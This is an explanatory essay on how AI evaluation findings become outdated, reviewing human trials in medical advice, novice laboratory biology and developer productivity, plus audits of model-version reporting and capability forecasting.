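Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later and Fable 5.2 ten weeks after that. The first two each had a successor before their first six-monthly update would have been due, so the triggers for an update are likely to matter more than the six-month schedule. The exemption for unchanged models also has a weakness, because people can discover new abilities in a model that has stayed the same. OpenAI, for example, nearly tripled Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings. The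 duty to update a report whose conclusions no longer hold might cover such a discovery, but only if the developer notices it.

Developers' own safety assessments mostly follow new releases. For instance, OpenAI assessed GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol separately against its risk thresholds, and only Astra reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement. A result for one model therefore cannot be assumed to apply to the other.

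Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, also relies on Risk Reports. Outside reviewers can find weaknesses in such a report without running the model again. METR (2026) reviewed part of the February report and judged in May that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought that a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about risk because its sample was too small and its questions were badly framed.

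Anthropic has since committed to embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within the company. They could test a model whenever it changes instead of waiting for a release or a six-month deadline. How much the public learns would still depend on what the company lets the evaluators publish.

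## Three human trials and the age of the models they tested

Measuring what people achieve with a model's help takes far longer than rerunning a benchmark. Approvals and recruitment slow any trial, and a demanding task can take participants weeks.

Such trials are also hard to repeat. People remember the medical cases they have worked through, so a repeat needs new people or new tasks, whereas a model can be given the same questions again with no memory of its last attempt. The trials also need a comparison group that works without AI, and as AI spreads through search engines and office software, fewer people do so or are willing to.

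Between August 2024 and August 2025, researchers ran randomised trials in medicine, biology and software using AI models that newer ones have since overtaken. The trials differ in how long their results took to appear and in how much a better model might change those results.

### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether LLMs help ordinary people decide what to do about their symptoms. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Each of 1,298 participants in the UK played the patient in up to two scenarios. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they thought relevant.

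The researchers, led from the University of Oxford, randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups could chat with a model: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
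|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Participants using these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for participants without a model as for those with one. The two groups did not differ significantly in the course of action they chose.

The conversation logs show where the right answers went missing. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with an average of 94.9% when they worked alone. Participants' final answers contained one only about half as often as the conversations did. As a rough calculation:

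94.9% × 0.72 × 0.50 ≈ 34%

Here 0.72 is the fraction of the conditions the model knew that it also mentioned in conversation, and 0.50 is the fraction of those that participants included in their answers. If a newer model knew every condition and the two fractions stayed the same, its users would score about 36%. If it also asked better questions and so mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, they would score about 48%. The calculation is approximate, partly because participants could also name conditions the model had not mentioned.

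Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the same bleed on the brain to GPT-4o in similar words, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to get emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

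#### The gap at testing and at publication

The team collected its data between 21 August and 14 October 2024, when GPT-4o was three to five months old. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the models were state of the art at that time. That is a fair description of GPT-4o at the start of testing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best model on Epoch AI's index, was barely ahead:

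gap at the start of testing = 130 − 128.8 = 1.2 points

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, three weeks into data collection. The gap for GPT-4o therefore grew during the trial, though probably to less than the 14 points by which the full o1 led it that December. Llama 3 and Command R+ had larger gaps because they came out a month before GPT-4o and were weaker on the index.

Bean and colleagues posted a preprint in April 2025, and the journal article appeared online on 9 February 2026. The 483 days between the last test and the article divide as follows:

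| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis and writing | 14 October 2024 to 4 May 2025 | 202 |
| Submission to acceptance | 4 May to 22 October 2025 | 171 |
| Acceptance to online publication | 22 October 2025 to 9 February 2026 | 110 |

GPT-4o was already 21.2 points behind the frontier when GPT-5 came out, six months before the article. At the frontier's average pace, those six months would have added about 7 points:

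gap at publication ≈ 21.2 + 7 ≈ 28 points

The team had started with a recent model, so nearly all of GPT-4o's lag came from the time spent on research and publication. A quicker journal could have saved months, but the gap would still have grown between testing and submission.

#### Roose's objection and Reiter's answer

Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist, pointed out that participants had used only three models, according to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*. Axios adds that OpenAI had since upgraded ChatGPT to GPT-5.2 and that Command R+ is much less prominent than Claude or Gemini.

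Bean and colleagues chose GPT-4o for its large number of users, Llama 3 because developers could build specialised medical models on its open weights, and Command R+ because it searches the internet before answering. These reasons suit a study of what the public might use in 2024, but the results are not current in 2026.

The objection applies most clearly to the University of Oxford's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, in which Rebecca Payne, one of the trial's doctors, says that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". Her claim is about current AI in general, but it is drawn from three models of spring 2024. The journal article is more careful. It calls the results a lower bound and expects newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but leaves open whether real users would benefit. Even "lower bound" assumes that people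 would do no worse with newer models, which the trial could not test.

The computer scientist Ehud Reiter uses the same trial to argue that old models can still be informative. Reiter, in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, agrees that rankings of obsolete models matter little. GPT-4o's users did better than Command R+'s, but that does not mean GPT-5.4 would beat Cohere's newer Command A. He finds it much more interesting when several models share a failure, because this may point to a limitation of the technology. Here, all three knew most of the relevant conditions but did much worse when a member of the public had to describe the case. (He misreads the average number of conditions people named as a success rate, but his argument does not depend on it.)

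Independent evidence suggests that this difficulty is not limited to the three chatbots. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis. Diagnosis depends heavily on getting the story from the patient, and tests that supply a well-written case skip this step.

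Still, some of the failure common to all three models may come from the test setting rather than their shared technology. Users of all three worked through the same ten scenarios on the same chat page, acting out symptoms they did not have, for a fee of £2.25. Communication also depends partly on the model, since developers can train a chatbot to ask, for example, whether a headache came on suddenly.

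Reiter's description of the models as having enough medical knowledge also fits only half of the results. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the wrong course of action in 44% of cases on average. A more capable model could make fewer of these errors with the same users.

Roose gives a reason to doubt that the old score still holds, and Reiter gives a reason to expect some of the problem to remain, but neither provides a score for people using a current model. Reiter acknowledges that GPT-5.4 might do better, but says anyone who claims it does needs experimental data.

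#### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the Oxford trial with newer models. The team plans a similar study in other countries and languages and over time, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026).

Participants' fees would not be a serious obstacle to repeating the trial, as they came to about £2,900 in the original, and data collection took less than eight weeks. But the scenarios are now public, so they may be in newer models' training data. The control group would also be different, because search engines made limited use of AI summaries in 2024, whereas participants searching today might get an AI answer without asking for one.

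A larger trial in China may come closest to a re-test. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* compares people using an LLM with people using internet search. It lists 6,360 participants and a study period from late April to 1 July 2025. The registry describes the model only as an "LLM-based AI Dialogue Bot", and no results appear to have come out.

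Other researchers have tested newer models without human users:

- *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) collected 211 mistakes, checked by medical experts, and tested whether 12 models avoided them. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 got at least 39% right, while GPT-4o got at most 15%. The researchers drew the set from mistakes that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had reproduced, so 39% is not GPT-5's success rate in ordinary conversations.
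- *MedPI* (2026) tested models on simulated patients. GPT-5 did comparatively well, but its scores were still far below what safe use would require.
- *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health, a newer OpenAI product, by Ramaswamy and colleagues. It recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes the design: 60 written cases, each under 16 conditions, for 960 answers in all.

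The comparison with GPT-4o suggests progress, and the ChatGPT Health results suggest that serious errors remain. But the Oxford team's experiment shows why neither can replace a trial with people. When GPT-4o played the patient, the simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did. Their scores on each scenario were also unrelated to the human scores.

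### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI companies and governments worry that LLMs could help untrained people acquire dangerous biological skills. Models do well on written biology tests, but practical work also requires skills that are hard to learn from text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help with the practical work.

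The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of about 23,000 paid hours, which makes this trial much harder to repeat than the Oxford one.

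The LLM group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the safety classifiers switched off. During the trial, the group also got access to GPT-5 on 7 August, the day of its release, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August.

This policy kept the capability gap small during testing, but it also changed the treatment. GPT-5 arrived on day 28 of 39, so most of the work used older models. The preprint followed on 18 February 2026, six months after the last session. By November, even GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the trial, was 24 points behind Claude Fable 5.2.

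#### A null result with a wide interval

The main measure was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people in the LLM group completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with LLMs either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

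The trial had too few successes to distinguish these possibilities. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. It had about a 27% chance of missing even a tripling.

After seeing how few people finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that LLMs make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. The LLM group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In cell culture, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

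The trial therefore supports a modest benefit from mid-2025 models better than it supports no benefit. The upper limit of 2.62 applies only to those models, used by those novices in that laboratory. It does not measure how much a 2026 model could help, and the 5.2% cannot show that current models are safe. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate of risk from frontier models. They note that specialised biology models had already improved since the trial, and that better tools and more practised users could also increase the benefit.

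#### Model errors and novice users

Some of the difficulty arose because the models often gave wrong answers on one of the more technical tasks. How participants used the models may also have contributed. About 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image, and people who used the models more did not do better in cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show hand movements that text can only describe.

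Novices benefited much more on tasks they could do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to LLMs raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The 4.16-fold gain reported in the paper is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold. The two experiments differed in their tasks and participants, so the contrast does not prove that hands-on skill was the obstacle in the laboratory, but it does show that using either result in place of the other would be misleading.

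No one appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Until someone does, changes in models' scores on written biology tests will remain indirect evidence of what novices can do with the models' help.

### Software developers with early-2025 tools

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) only about a month after testing ended. METR later ran a follow-up.

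They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 real tasks from these projects, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. They then estimated:

effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

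Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine-learning experts 38%.

Testing ran from February to June 2025. Developers could choose any AI tool, and mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues call these tools state of the art for the period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already well behind o1 on Epoch AI's general index, though that index is only a rough guide to programming ability.

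OpenAI released GPT-5 a month after the paper appeared. Becker and colleagues had written that future models might speed up developers even in the same setting. Their result concerned experienced people using earlier models on code they knew well, so "AI slows down programmers" was always too broad a summary.

#### The follow-up

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. A negative number in the table means tasks took less time when AI was allowed.

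| Experiment | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The first two rows show a 19% slowdown and, within a year, an 18% speedup, but they describe different groups because six of the original developers are missing from the later one. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference in results, since the intervals overlap only slightly. A fairer comparison would use the early-2025 result for just the ten developers who returned.

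Selection bias was a larger problem. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, so those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to be missing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

The developers who did take part also held back some of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI would cut six of them to 90 minutes and four to 50 minutes:

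| | Without AI | With AI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tasks | 1,000 minutes | 740 minutes | 26% |
| The six tasks submitted | 600 minutes | 540 minutes | 10% |

If the developer submits only the first six, a perfectly run experiment will find a 10% reduction when the true figure is 26%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because the developer chooses what to submit beforehand.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the longest ones, the average time without AI would look too short, and AI would again seem less helpful than it was. Others ran AI agents in the background while doing something else, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

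METR thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that its raw figures likely understate the effect. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The follow-up is good reason not to treat the original slowdown as current, but it does not give a reliable new estimate.

The design becomes less reliable as AI improves, because fewer developers will agree to work without AI as they come to rely on it. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back tasks that suit AI, but would be less like their normal work. Another option is to randomly assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. That would reduce how much developers select their tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the experiment would be less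 able to detect an effect.

### What a better model could change

A finding depends on capability when the model fails even though it has the information it needs. It depends on use when the model could have given the right answer but the person didn't get it or didn't act on it. The medical and biology trials both show evidence of each, though only the medical trial tested the models alone on the same cases.

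| Trial | Limits of the model | Limits in how people used it |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Wrong course of action in 44% of cases, even with the full scenario | Incomplete descriptions, and correct suggestions left out of the final answer |
| Hong and colleagues | Wrong answers on a technical task | Trouble getting useful answers and, possibly, a lack of hands-on skill |
| Becker and colleagues | Slower work with early-2025 tools, though the experiment did not isolate the model's part | Belief that AI had saved time when it had not |

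The software result has already shifted, but the new tools changed how people worked as well as what the models could do. During 2025, more developers began using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out many steps of a task without supervision. METR cannot say how much of any speedup came from better models, different working habits or the tasks people chose to submit. Faster tools would not necessarily correct developers' mistaken belief about their own speed, which was a separate finding, and METR still treats their estimates of speedup as unreliable.

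A coding agent can read the project and run its own tests, so a better one may need less from the developer. A medical chatbot still needs the patient to describe the symptoms, and a novice in a laboratory still has to handle the equipment. Better models could help with both by asking the right question or explaining a technique more clearly, but measuring how much they help would require another trial with people.

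## What an old result still shows about current models

If a model passed a valid test in 2024, the result still shows that at least one AI system could do that task in 2024. Later systems may be able to do tasks that a 2024 model failed. For example, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 62.7% by September.

A model that fails a test may be able to pass it with a better harness. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness, and it solved about 33% of the problems. With the best public harness known to use it, the same model solved 62.2%.

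An old test that a model passed still shows that AI can do the task, but not that it can do it reliably. If a model solved a problem once in 20 attempts, AI can solve that problem, but nobody could depend on that model to do it. An old failure is weaker evidence about current models because a newer one may succeed, and this matters for safety tests. A finding that a model cannot help someone make a weapon may be a poor guide to current risk after the next release, while a finding that a model can help remains true of that model.

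### When an old success does not carry over

A success is evidence of ability only if the test was sound. If a model saw the questions and answers in training (contamination), it may have scored well from memory and could fail on new questions of the same kind. Balloccu and colleagues audited 255 studies of ChatGPT and found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models within a year (cited by Gringras and Salahshoor). Exposure does not prove that a model learned the answers. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for inflated scores among frontier models on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and found no clear evidence of contamination.

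Refusals are another exception. A newer model may be able to do a task but decline it, or its developer may pass the request to an older model, as Iacono notes about Claude Fable 5.

Later models can also get worse at particular tasks, as GPT-4 may have done on prime numbers between March and June 2023. A higher ECI does not rule out such losses, because the index combines many benchmarks, and gains on most can hide a loss on one.

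A product can change while its model stays the same. A chatbot that answered questions about the news correctly last year may get them wrong this year because its developer changed the search tool.

Of these exceptions, only contamination casts doubt on the original success. The others affect whether someone can get the same result today.

### Four kinds of claim

Findings in the same paper can become outdated at different speeds, so Iacono proposes judging each claim separately and sorts claims into four types. The examples below come from a hypothetical study of an AI mathematics tutor in schools.

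| Claim type | Example | How quickly it may date |
|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | The model solves 62% of algebra problems, more than two rivals | Quickly, after a major new model or a change of harness |
| Deployed behaviour | The tutor refuses to give full solutions and takes nine seconds to reply | Quickly, when the product, its rules or the access route changes |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | Most mistakes come from misread diagrams | Variable, since a pattern can outlast the score |
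| Human and institutional effects | Pupils accept wrong answers as readily as right ones | Often more slowly, but the model still matters |

Suppose the school switches to a model that solves 90% of the problems. The 62% figure no longer describes its tutor, and the ranking may have changed too. Diagrams might still cause most of the remaining mistakes. Pupils might trust the tutor as much as before, or more, but they would see fewer wrong answers and so be misled less often.

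Iacono cites developers' own figures to illustrate how fast capability claims can change. OpenAI reported 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5. It also reported that GPT-5 made about 45% fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on questions resembling real web searches. The gains from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 were smaller, between 5.8 and 15.1 points on four benchmarks. These comparisons involved different prompts, tools and harnesses, so they don't isolate the effect of the newer model.

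Iacono proposes the scheme with "half-lives" as a metaphor and does not estimate a half-life for any type of claim. The scheme grew out of an audit of 40 papers, which recorded how old the tested models were but not which conclusions later turned out to be wrong. The audit therefore cannot confirm that findings about AI's effects on people become outdated more slowly than capability scores. METR's experiments with software developers are a reason to doubt it, because the measured effect of AI on their working speed may have reversed within a year.

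Different readers might also sort the same claim differently. For example, "AI tutors mislead pupils" could be a claim about the product, its errors or the pupils.

### How often abstracts make general claims

Claims about what AI can do now are among the fastest to become outdated, and many abstracts make them about AI as a whole. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts in their audit make class-level claims (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%).

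They could not read all 18,565 abstracts themselves, so a language model labelled them. It marked about 42% as making class-level claims. A comparison with papers that people had coded showed that it detected about 75% of these claims and wrongly flagged about 5% of the other abstracts. A simple correction gives nearly the same result as the audit's more detailed method:

true share ≈ (0.42 − 0.05) ÷ (0.75 − 0.05) ≈ 53%

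The estimate also depends on human judgement. Using one coder's labels as the standard gives 50.2%, and using the other's gives 58.6%.

The odds that an abstract makes a class-level claim rose by 23% with each publication year. At that rate, if 45% of abstracts made such claims in one year, about 50% would in the next. The language model detected these claims about equally well in earlier and later papers, so better detection does not explain the rise.

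Some class-level claims are justified. One valid pass by one model is enough to show that "AI can pass this exam," but one failure does not show that "AI cannot pass this exam." The audit counts both claims as class-level. It also does not distinguish a conclusion based on many frontier models from one based on a single weak model. The 52.5% therefore estimates how common general wording is, and the share of abstracts that go beyond their evidence is probably lower.

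### Papers with several problems at once

A general claim is more misleading when the tested model was far behind the frontier and readers cannot tell how the team set it up. Gringras and Salahshoor count a paper as a "compound failure" if it meets all three of these conditions:

- Its best tested model was at least 12 ECI points behind the frontier on the evaluation date.
- Its configuration was weak or unclear. The team used a basic prompt or default effort when a stronger setup was already known for that model family, or did not report whether it had turned on reasoning or provided tools.
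- Its abstract makes a class-level claim, and the study has no human or professional comparison.

They found 790 such papers (8.9%) among 8,921 in medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning, fields where they would expect a comparison with human performance.

The result depends heavily on the definition. If either a class-level claim or a missing human comparison satisfies the last condition, the rate rises to 36.8%. If the configuration must be deficient in all three ways, only one of 9,434 papers qualifies. Raising the required gap from 12 points to 16.72 lowers the rate to 5.4%.

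The rate also depends on how the audit interprets unclear model names. It normally treats "ChatGPT" without a version as GPT-3.5. Treating it as the best OpenAI model then available in ChatGPT lowers the rate to 5.9%. Most papers give no test date, and for these the audit usually assumes a date 180 days before publication.

The 8.9% is best read as the share of papers with several overlapping reasons for caution, because a paper that meets all three conditions can still reach a conclusion that holds for the newest model.

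### Whether negative findings come from older models

If many reports of AI failing exist only because researchers tested old models, papers with negative conclusions should have larger capability gaps than papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor tested this on 12,660 papers, controlling for field, year and journal.

Their main model found no such association. The gap was 0.29 points smaller in papers with negative conclusions, with a 95% interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. Even the upper end is tiny beside 10.45 points, the median gap between tested models and the frontier in the audit's full sample. Results for smaller groups of papers pointed in different directions:

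| Papers | Gap in negative papers minus gap in positive papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.29 | −0.79 to 0.20 |
| Published in 2024 | +0.76 | 0.14 to 1.38 |
| Published in 2025 or later | −0.89 | −1.61 to −0.17 |
| Journal articles | +0.90 | 0.08 to 1.73 |
| Preprints | −1.72 | −2.55 to −0.88 |

It would be unfair to cite only the journal articles to support the suspicion, or only the preprints to reject it, because the audit fitted this model to 14 versions of the data without correcting for the number of comparisons. The language model's labels of conclusions as positive or negative also matched the human standard slightly less often than the audit's plan required, and random labelling errors would tend to hide a real association.

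Even an association of exactly zero between negative findings and older models would leave open what newer models can do. Teams with better models may choose harder tasks and so report failures just as often as teams with weaker ones, even if every one of those failures would disappear on the next model. The audit compared different papers on different tasks and reran none of them, so it does not show that a conclusion would reverse on a newer model.

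### Projecting an old score onto a newer model

Gringras and Salahshoor warn against using the capability gap to estimate how a newer model would do on particular tasks.

Suppose a team gives legal questions to two models. The one at ECI 129 gets 30% right, and the one at ECI 136 gets 50%. To predict the score of a model at ECI 150, the team assumes that the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, called the logit, rises in a straight line with ECI:

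logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

logit at ECI 129 = ln(0.30 ÷ 0.70) = −0.847

logit at ECI 136 = ln(0.50 ÷ 0.50) = 0

slope = 0.847 ÷ 7 = 0.121 per ECI point

logit at ECI 150 = 0 + 14 × 0.121 = 1.69

predicted accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.69)) ≈ 84%

If the team had tested only the weaker model, it could not have calculated a slope. Using WeirdML's shallow slope (0.08) instead would give a prediction of 70%, and using ARC-AGI's steep slope (0.21) would give 97%. If general ability made no difference to these questions, the prediction would stay at 30%.

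Two models do give a slope, but a fragile one. ECI 150 is twice as far from the stronger model as the two tested models are from each other, so the calculation is equivalent to:

logit at ECI 150 = 3 × (logit at ECI 136) − 2 × (logit at ECI 129)

An error in the stronger model's logit therefore counts three times, and an error in the weaker model's counts twice. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different predictions:

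| Assumption | Predicted accuracy at ECI 150 |
|---|---|
| Both scores and both ECI values are exact | 84% |
| Each model answered 100 questions | 56% to 96% (95% interval) |
| Each model answered 1,000 questions | 77% to 90% (95% interval) |
| The weaker model's ECI is wrong by two points | 79% or 91% |
| The questions have four options, and the team corrects for guessing | 97% |
| A tenth of the questions have faulty answers, so no model can exceed 90% | 80% |

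The intervals treat the two scores as independent and account only for chance variation in which questions the team asked. Asking more questions would not show whether the line stays straight beyond ECI 136.

The line also describes the model working alone. In the Oxford trial, people using chatbots scored far lower than the chatbots did alone, so a projection of a chatbot's solo score would not predict its users' scores.

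### Forecasts checked on later models

Forecasts based on many models have done reasonably well over short periods. Pimpale and colleagues divided 38 models with scores on six benchmarks into four groups by release date. They fitted curves to the oldest group and predicted the next group's scores, then added that group to the data and repeated the process.

The best predictor was a single score, similar to the ECI, that summarised each model's results on the other benchmarks. Its typical error was 6.8 percentage points, compared with 14.6 points when using only the release date. A general capability score can therefore help predict results on another benchmark, but even the forecasts with the least data used about ten models, compared with two in the legal example.

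These tests also covered short time gaps, some of only two months. There were few frontier models to check, and most of the data came from before reasoning models became common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* raises a similar concern about extending the trend in general capability. Every model that advanced the frontier after the paper's October 2024 cutoff was a reasoning model, and another change in what drives progress could make a simple forecast inaccurate.

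Zhang and colleagues tested a different relationship, between the computing power used in a model's first stage of training and the score its best versions reach after further training. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve meant to lie above 98% of open-weight models, then checked how many models from the next period fell below it. On four benchmarks, the share was within 2 percentage points of 98%. Even a 2-point shortfall, though, would mean that 4% of models exceeded the curve, twice the intended share.

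Mathematics was the clearest exception. Newer models scored above the curve more often than expected because developers were getting better results from the same amount of initial computing power. An old mathematics score would therefore have been a poor guide even to later models of the same size. Zhang and colleagues also limited their main checks to amounts of computing power that the earlier models covered. The legal example is harder because it requires predicting beyond the range of the tested models.

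Errors in a benchmark can also make a forecast inaccurate. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best AI agents would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026, and thought this might be too low because they had not allowed for advances in reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 80.8%, though another system may have scored higher. Their curve assumed that a perfect model could reach 100%, but the faulty tests OpenAI later found may have capped scores at about 84%.

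## Reporting the tested model and updating the result

Readers often have to guess how an old score relates to current models because the paper leaves out details its authors knew. A few sentences in the methods section would show how far behind the tested model was. If a better model is likely to change a conclusion, the authors can also repeat part of the test.

### What readers need to know

Suppose a team gives GPT-4o 600 written emergency cases in March 2025 and asks how urgently each patient needs treatment. The journal accepts the paper in August 2025 and publishes it in September. Readers need eight details to place the result:

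| Detail | Entry for this invented study | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact snapshot | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | OpenAI released two later snapshots under the same name |
| Access route | OpenAI's API, with a separate request for each case | A chatbot may add memory or hidden instructions |
| Evaluation date | 3–7 March 2025 | Readers need it to calculate the lag at testing |
| Tier and reason for choice | A flagship when released, chosen because a hospital's supplier used it | The result answers a question about that supplier's tool |
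| Reasoning mode | None available | Later models may do better by reasoning at length |
| Tools | None, and no web search | The same model might do better with them |
| Harness | The team's own script, with one attempt per case | Another harness could change the score |
| Newer models at publication | GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025 | Readers can see that the frontier has moved |

*Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) explains that the access route matters because a chatbot's answer can depend on earlier questions in the same conversation. Through an API, each request is independent unless the researchers include earlier exchanges. A chatbot labelled "gpt-4o" may also run any of several snapshots without notice, so the access date may be the best clue to which one was tested.

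In many studies, the access date is the main clue to which version of a model was tested. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* (Shan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies, 24 of which used models through official websites. Only 18 of the 30 gave an access date or version, and the review's table lists dates for all 18 but no exact snapshots.

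The table lists a team as using GPT-4o in December 2023, five months before OpenAI released it. The date may refer to something else, such as when the team collected its cases, or it may be a mistake. Readers can spot the problem only because the table gives both the model and the date.

### How often papers give these details

Gringras and Salahshoor searched the full text of the papers they could retrieve, about a quarter of their collection:

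| Detail | Papers that gave it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation date | 877 of 4,757 | 18.4% |
| Reasoning mode, if the model had one | 111 of 524 | 21.2% |
| Every configuration item that applied | 36 of 3,052 | 1.18% |

The last row covers up to six items: reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tools, scaffolding, use of several agents, and prompting strategy. Papers reported prompting strategy most often (71.9%) and tool use least often (5.6%).

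The 1.18% is low partly because one omission is enough for a paper to fail. A paper with an independent 50% chance of reporting each of six required items would report all six only 1.6% of the time. Some omissions may also be harmless. A team that gave its model no tools may not have thought to say so, although readers cannot distinguish this from a team that used tools and did not report them.

Full disclosure rose from 0.60% of papers in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026. Reporting of evaluation dates shows no clear trend.

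#### Why another audit found higher rates

Ko, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, found much better reporting in 159 papers, all published between November 2022 and June 2024 in medical journals in the top tenth of their specialties. Of these papers, 50.9% gave the date on which the researchers queried the model.

Part of the difference comes from the field. In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, 28% of medical papers gave an evaluation date, compared with 5% of papers on coding. Comparing medicine with medicine therefore removes about 30% of the gap between the two audits:

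(28 − 18.4) ÷ (50.9 − 18.4) ≈ 0.30

Gringras and Salahshoor expect leading journals to have better reporting, which may explain much of the remaining difference. The methods also differed. Ko and colleagues had two people read each paper and its supplementary files, while Gringras and Salahshoor had a language model search the retrieved PDFs and told it not to accept substitutes such as the submission date. A date that appeared only in a supplement could therefore count in the first audit and be missing from the second.

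Papers in leading journals still often omitted details about their tests. Of the papers Ko and colleagues reviewed, only 6.3% reported whether the model could use information from the web, and 49.1% gave the exact prompts.

All 159 papers named the model and 96.9% gave its version, but a version can be as broad as "GPT-4". Iacono looked for a dated snapshot or an equally precise identifier and found one in only 7 of 40 papers.

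### What the guidelines ask for

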